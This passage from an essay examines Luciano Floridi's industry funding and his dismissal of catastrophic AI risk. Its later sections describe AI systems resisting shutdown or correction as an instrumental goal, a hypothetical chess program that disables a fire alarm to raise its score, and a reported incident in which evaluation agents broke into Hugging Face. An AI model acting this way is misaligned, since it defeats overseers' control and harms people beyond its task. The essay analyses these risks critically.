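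Floridi's reply does not answer this accusation. Suppose 100 scholars each write one paper a year on AI policy, and half think voluntary codes are worth trying while half want bans. A company gives grants to 20 scholars in the first group, who hire assistants and now write four papers a year each. The first group then produces 110 papers a year, and the second still produces 50. The share of papers friendly to voluntary codes has risen from 50% to 69%, although nobody has changed their mind and all 20 grant-holders can truthfully say that the company never influenced them.

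It is harder to tell whether companies selected Floridi in this way. He has said that he used to argue often for self-regulation as a first step that laws should follow, a position a technology company could accept. The order of events in one episode is also consistent with such selection. In January 2017, Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt published an article arguing that European data law gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to Williams, Google then gave the three a grant to work on auditing such decisions, and the Oxford Internet Institute said the grant had paid for a workshop at the company.

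But arguing that a law does not contain a right is different from opposing that right, and Floridi was prominent enough to attract money from almost anyone who funded this field, including public bodies. Mittelstadt's work is also hard to square with the critics' account, since DeepMind supported some of it in 2018 and a year later he published his case against relying on principles. Critics could reply that companies can tolerate this criticism as well, but if they can say that about every criticism a funded scholar makes, no evidence could count against their accusation.

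### Steering the questions

Funding may also affect which questions scholars ask. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, told Clarke and colleagues that influence includes "the kind of questions you ask yourself". They found a mild example in a network of economists that Google supports through a Belgian university. One of the network's managers said that Google never interfered with research but sometimes suggested topics, such as the Digital Markets Act, a law that threatened Google's business.

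The most widely cited numbers come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. The Abdallas looked up the funding of research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of these professors, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. The Abdallas could establish for 33 of the 49 whether they had ever received a grant or award from a large technology company. Of those 33, 19 (58%) had. When past jobs and support during graduate study were also counted, the number rose to 32.

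The 58% figure could be far from the true share because it leaves out 16 professors whose funding the Abdallas could not determine. If none of the 16 had taken company money, the share would be 39%, and if all of them had, it would be 71%. Among all the AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 had received company money, which is also 58%, so those who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have it than their colleagues. This suggests that companies support AI research in general at these universities, and it gives no sign that they single out ethicists.

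Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that they could not prove any intention to influence research, that their results do not apply to all academics, and that most researchers mean well. They had nothing like the internal documents that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. Their sample also contains no philosophers and nobody at Oxford, and the study measures financial ties without testing whether funded professors chose different questions from unfunded ones. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that some researchers welcomed the tobacco comparison, while another conference had rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

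Even so, if this accusation were properly tested, I would expect it to be the one that best fits a research group like Floridi's.

Much of the group's best-known work on AI, including principles, tools and audits, helps organisations build and use AI systems responsibly. Companies have good reason to pay for that work, but less reason to pay for research into whether a few firms should have so much power over information, although Floridi raised that question himself in the Pacific Standard profile. Governments also wanted the practical work, so company money may have made little difference to what the group studied. Testing this would require comparing his group with a similar one that took no company money.

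### Disclosure

Critics sometimes add that scholars hide their funding, but on this point the record is fairly favorable to Floridi. Williams found two papers on algorithmic accountability, published since January 2018, that did not acknowledge DeepMind's support, but Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote them, and Floridi was not an author. Abdalla and Abdalla blur this by citing the 2017 article that Floridi wrote with Wachter and Mittelstadt, then saying that "the academics" went on to publish more papers without disclosing the connection.

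Oxford's replies to Williams were only partly satisfactory. The Oxford Internet Institute said that a small proportion of its funding came from business, that it named its corporate supporters on its website, and that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently acknowledged DeepMind's money in papers critical of the industry. A university spokesperson said that publications "will always acknowledge the source of any funding", which the two papers seem to contradict. The institute refused to disclose the value of its individual Google grants. In 2021 its director, Victoria Nash, told Clarke and colleagues that external funding did not compromise research and that many of its staff and students were among the strongest critics of technology firms.

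Breton said that Commission officials had scrutinised the declarations of interests from experts who applied in a personal capacity. But when EUobserver asked to see the declarations, the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data. Outsiders therefore cannot check what Floridi told the Commission or how it judged his ties.

Much less is public about Floridi's funding since he moved to Yale, a period his Oxford statement does not cover. Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest* (2024) reported that Yale's Schmidt Program on AI and national power co-sponsored ten workshops he led. The programme began with a gift from the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Eric Schmidt had sat with Floridi on Google's first council. This co-sponsorship is a small tie, and it does not show who pays for the centre.

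### Floridi's own list of abuses

In 2019 Floridi published a list of five abuses of ethics, all of which a company selling facial recognition to shops could commit. It practises ethics shopping if it searches the dozens of published codes for one that its product already satisfies. It practises bluewashing if it advertises an ethics board that has no power over the product, and ethics lobbying if it tells legislators that the board makes a new law unnecessary. Ethics dumping would be training the system on people's faces in a country with weak privacy law and selling the result in Europe. Ethics shirking would be taking less care over mistakes in places where the company expects that care to bring it less in return.

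Metzinger's better-known phrase "ethics washing" covers both bluewashing and lobbying. He argued that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", a line that Haggstrom (2019) quoted with approval. Floridi's distinction between bluewashing and lobbying is useful because a company can improve its image without delaying any law. Floridi recommended transparency, public education and certification against bluewashing, and good laws with effective enforcement against lobbying.

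Floridi conceded a good deal to his critics by listing sponsorship and powerless or uncritical advisory groups among the means of bluewashing. He did so in the same year that he joined Google's council, and he disclosed that membership in the article. But he dealt mainly with what companies do and how the public can see through it. He did not discuss the questions his critics were asking about him, such as what scholars should do when a company wants to use their names and whether they should take its money.

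### The end of self-regulation

By 2021 Floridi had concluded that the era of self-regulation was over. He thought it had come of age with Google's 2014 council, which he believed had achieved something. But he thought the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy used data from millions of Facebook users, and the failed Google council of 2019 showed how little companies would change on their own. He wanted the law to replace self-regulation as soon as possible, though he kept a role for "soft ethics", his term for doing more than the law requires.

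Floridi had always presented self-regulation as a complement to law, so this was less of a reversal than it may sound. He had still conceded the critics' main practical point. Metzinger had said in April 2019 that Europe needed rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". Floridi reached much the same view two years later, though he maintained that the voluntary approach had been worth trying and that working with industry on the expert group was nothing to regret.

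His change of emphasis is further evidence that his funders did not dictate his conclusions. It is a weaker defence against the complaint about buying time, because a debate can delay legislation even when everyone in it is sincere, and Floridi called the missed opportunity very costly. For example, Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group was also supposed to advise on regulation, but suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. The work was still on hold when the guidelines came out the following April, which suited DigitalEurope, whose members saw little need for stricter laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, so the suspension probably accounts for only a small part of the wait.

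## His dismissal of catastrophic risk and the objections to it

Floridi's reported threat to leave the expert group over a passage on very advanced AI fits a view he has defended for more than a decade. He expects AI to change society profoundly and accepts that people could do great harm with it. But he dismisses as science fiction the idea that AI systems might escape human control and enslave or destroy humanity.

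### His argument in four claims

Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, an essay for the Financial Times, answered Elon Musk, who had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A longer essay for the magazine Aeon, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, followed a few months later. His 2025 book *La differenza fondamentale* ("the fundamental difference") developed the theory behind both. Together they give the following argument:

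1. AI systems act successfully without understanding anything.
2. More of the same does not become intelligence, however much the systems improve.
3. AI could bring about such a catastrophe only if it were an intelligence on its way to surpassing ours.
4. Talk of such a catastrophe draws attention away from the harm that AI is already doing.

If the first three claims are true, nobody needs to fear a machine takeover. The last claim is that the fear itself does harm. Floridi seldom argues that only an intelligence could be so dangerous, and usually treats this as something his opponents already assume.

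One of those opponents in 2016 was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by 2045 people would no longer be able to understand or control AI. Floridi replied that such forecasts extrapolate from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors in computers doubles every two years, which describes growth in computing power, not intelligence. He wrote that his robot vacuum cleaner might get better at cleaning but would never book itself a holiday with his credit card, and that existing technology was no more a step towards full AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. In Aeon he accepted that true AI was logically possible but called it "utterly implausible".

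Floridi attributed the successes of machines to their surroundings. Carmakers build factories in which fairly simple robots can succeed, and he thought that people were adapting the rest of the world to machines in a similar way.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi describes AI as having "agency without intelligence", meaning that it can complete a task successfully without the understanding a person would need. He told ISSNAF that his phone plays chess far better than he does but has "the understanding of my grandmother's coffee pot". In *Esto no es inteligencia*, the Spanish edition of the 2025 book, Floridi (2026) compares the term "AI" with "horsepower". He expects that people will soon stop looking for intelligence in AI, just as nobody looks for a horse in an engine.

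In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Jeff Sanders set three conditions for agency. An agent must interact with its environment, be able to change its own state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. A program that learns from experience can meet all three without having a mind.

In an interview with Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto (2024) in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence*, Floridi explained why he denies that AI understands anything. He endorsed the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which somebody who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He also imagined a person and an AI system each completing a 5,000-piece jigsaw. The person knows what the picture shows and puts blue pieces with the sea or the sky, while the AI system works from the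 blank side and finishes the puzzle by matching shapes, without knowing what it shows.

Floridi also compared ChatGPT to a dishwasher. A visitor who finds clean dishes on his table can't tell whether he or the dishwasher washed them, but that doesn't show that he and the dishwasher are alike. In the same way, he said, a reader who can't tell whether he or ChatGPT wrote a poem has learned nothing about whether ChatGPT understands poetry.

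### What he holds now

Floridi held to his view after chatbots arrived. In an essay in Letras Libres (2023), he wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, neither reason nor understand and are not a step towards the AI of science fiction. In September 2026 he told ISSNAF that he had made his case in an Italian newspaper column in February 2020 and had "not changed my mind". He described enthusiasts and prophets of doom as allies, because both present AI as an intelligence about to overtake ours.

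Floridi has also become blunter about motives. He calls the theory of an AI apocalypse the sum of "disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed" in the title of an interview, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação* (2026), which Brazil's Instituto Humanitas Unisinos republished on 3 December. In the headline of a September interview with the Argentine newspaper Perfil, he advises adopting AI intelligently and critically instead of trying to slow it down.

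His opinion of what AI can do has changed much more. In 2024 he told Vilaça and colleagues that anyone outside the AI community who had seen real AI knew it was "not really very good at all". By September 2026, he was listing diagnosis, checking legal documents, advanced mathematics and drafting a holiday budget among the things that AI does without understanding.

### Can better results count against him?

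In the Financial Times, Floridi had cited "no progress" on the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince judges in a written conversation that it is human. A judge in a 2015 contest had told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute tests in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at once. Judges took the language model GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time.

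AI's mathematical results from 2026 are much harder to dismiss. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI described how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Another AI model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

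AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also improved at ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its latest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

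None of this refutes the claim that AI understands nothing. If we can't tell from clean dishes who washed them, we can't tell from a correct proof whether its author understood it. By Floridi's reasoning, no result of this kind could count against the claim.

Evidence about what happens inside a system might help show whether it understands anything. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and that altering this internal board changed the model's predicted moves to match. In terms of Floridi's jigsaw, a system that had seen only the blank side had worked out something of the picture. Floridi could answer that a record of the board is still not understanding, but he would then have to explain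 what else understanding requires, and his examples of the dishwasher and the coffee pot don't do that.

A more serious difficulty is that "more of the same does not become intelligence" can mean either that better systems will still lack understanding or that they will stop well short of human abilities. Floridi's image of the tree suggests a limit on abilities, since a climber who reaches the top can go no higher. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against such a limit, but they do not affect the claim about understanding. Only a limit on abilities would reassure people who worry about what AI may do, because a system without understanding could still do what they fear.

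Floridi's point about surroundings is still somewhat persuasive. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a program can check every step of a formal proof, so success there doesn't guarantee success in a hospital or a ministry. But he also told ISSNAF that people are digitising the world to fit AI. If he is right, AI will be able to act effectively in more and more places without understanding any of them, which seems a reason for more caution.

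### Danger without understanding

The main objection to Floridi's argument is that a system needs only competence and a badly specified goal to be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed this objection against sceptics in general, not Floridi in particular. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that would far outperform people in nearly every field, and left open whether it would be conscious. Russell wrote the same year that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

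Their reasoning begins with how hard it is to write down what people want. Any goal that designers give a system will leave out many things they care about, just as King Midas forgot his food and his daughter when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A system that is good at finding ways to reach its goal will find some that its designers never considered, and some of these may damage what the goal left out. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if the system keeps running, controls more resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A sufficiently capable system would therefore tend to make itself harder to switch off or correct, even if nobody had designed it to preserve itself.

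Floridi told Vilaça and colleagues that when a fire alarm goes off, a human chess player leaves the building, while a chess program plays on until it burns. He meant this to show how little the program understands. But suppose a company gives a far more capable program access to the building's controls and scores it by the number of games it finishes. The program can learn from its records that games break off whenever the alarm sounds, and it can improve its score by disabling the alarm. To do this, it only needs to predict the effect on its score and be able to turn the alarm off, even if it doesn't know what fire is or that people can die in one.

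Floridi's phone could not do this, because it has neither the access nor the range of skills. He might add that this kind of planning requires an understanding of context that no AI system will have. That would be a prediction about what systems without understanding cannot do, and such predictions have often been wrong over the past decade.

His own work also makes it hard for him to claim that only an intelligent system could pose a catastrophic risk. In 2004 he and Sanders argued that agents without minds can do evil, and that people may need to modify, isolate or delete them. In the preface to his 2025 book, he writes that agency without intelligence is as revolutionary as the creation of new intelligent actors would be, though different in kind. If its effects can be that large, he needs a separate argument that its dangers cannot be equally large.

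The competence argument also has a weakness, because it shows only that a catastrophe is possible, not how likely it is. Designers can test systems, limit their access and correct their goals, and a disabled fire alarm is very far from the end of civilisation. Floridi complained to Vilaça and colleagues that warnings about AI come without experiments, margins of error or timelines, which is often fair. But in the same answer he said that "there is no such thing coming at any time in the future", and he gave no margin of error for that claim. He had just conceded that such an AI would be "a big problem" if anyone built it. The disagreement is therefore about how likely it is, and neither side can justify that much confidence.

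In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Floridi could reasonably treat this as a human failure, because people built the agents, set the task and did not contain them, and the agents could have broken in without understanding what they were doing. Those who side with Bostrom and Russell could accept this and still count the incident as support for their view, since the agents were competent enough to do serious damage that nobody had asked for. The incident counts against the idea that a system without understanding will stay within the limits people set for it, though it was not a catastrophe and doesn't show that one is likely.

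### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Floridi's complaint about distraction is a claim about how people behave, so researchers can test it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various risks from AI worried them.

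Participants worried much more about immediate harms, such as bias, than about existential risk. The headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe, but not less about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Floridi's claim, that the public has a fixed amount of worry and doomsday stories leave less of it for immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is weaker evidence about governments, newspapers and research funders, whose time and money are limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend that morning on facial recognition. Reading headlines in an experiment also differs from seeing years of news coverage, and the study measured what people said rather than what they did.

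Floridi's example from government gives his argument little support. He told ISSNAF that the EU's expert group spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance, and that "nobody needed a rogue superintelligence to fill the agenda". If so, years of public warnings about superintelligence had not kept the group from the subjects he considers important.

Floridi told Vilaça and colleagues that the real existential risk is that 800 million people have no clean water. The comparison is a strong appeal to conscience, but the same reasoning would count against work on biased hiring software, which is arguably also less urgent than clean water. Yet Floridi does not conclude that people should stop working on bias.

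Floridi also questioned the motives of the people now promoting the story, saying in the same interview that they make money from it or run large laboratories. He gave the example of Musk, who signed a letter calling for a halt to advanced AI because of the risks and then began buying the technology for his own AI company. Floridi has since made a similar complaint about the optimistic side of the industry. In the headline of Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026), he says that the big technology companies have sold too many promises.

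A company may well benefit if customers and investors think its product is powerful enough to be frightening. This is a good reason to check what its executives say, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. Not everyone who gives such warnings has this incentive, either. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. Floridi would not accept the same inference about himself, since he maintains that money from technology companies did not influence his conclusions.

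### Who answers for the damage?

Floridi's main reply to worries about autonomous systems is that people remain responsible for them. He told ISSNAF that a system that acts without understanding "cannot answer for what it does", so the people who designed, bought and deployed it must, however hard it becomes to say which of them. In the 2025 book, he suggests that the law may need to spread responsibility among several parties, and raises the possibility of new forms of strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

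This is a sensible rule for most accidents, and it blocks an excuse that companies might otherwise use, but it does not show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Rules about responsibility prevent harm mainly by making people careful in advance, and they do this less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $500 billion wants to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. Liability also deters nobody if the catastrophe would destroy the courts that would hear the case.

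Floridi also answers that other risks matter more. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa"* (2026), he describes a "good fear" of an extremely powerful tool, and the headline lists the real fears as who controls what, data and environmental impact. He also includes bias. The opening chapter of the book gives examples of these risks: facial recognition that misidentifies people, data centres that use huge amounts of electricity, and software that steers people's choices, from the next film they watch to the way they vote.

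These harms deserve the attention he wants for them, but pointing to them doesn't answer the objection that AI could also be dangerous on a much larger scale. Some of his other examples support that objection. In the same chapter he warns of attackers who use AI to exploit software flaws automatically and on a large scale, and of AI in war reducing the time for human decisions to seconds. Later in the book he conjectures that generative AI is inherently fallible. Someone who accepted all this could reasonably worry about a military system making a mistake too quickly for any officer to correct, without believing that the system understands anything.

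In 2016, Floridi saw "a serious risk" that people would misuse smart technology "to the detriment of both the species and the planet". He therefore accepts that people could cause a catastrophe by using AI badly, but rejects the idea that AI could cause one by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. This distinction is clear enough when a person chooses every step, but much less clear when a person gives an agent a goal and the agent causes harm through a step that it chose and the person never saw.
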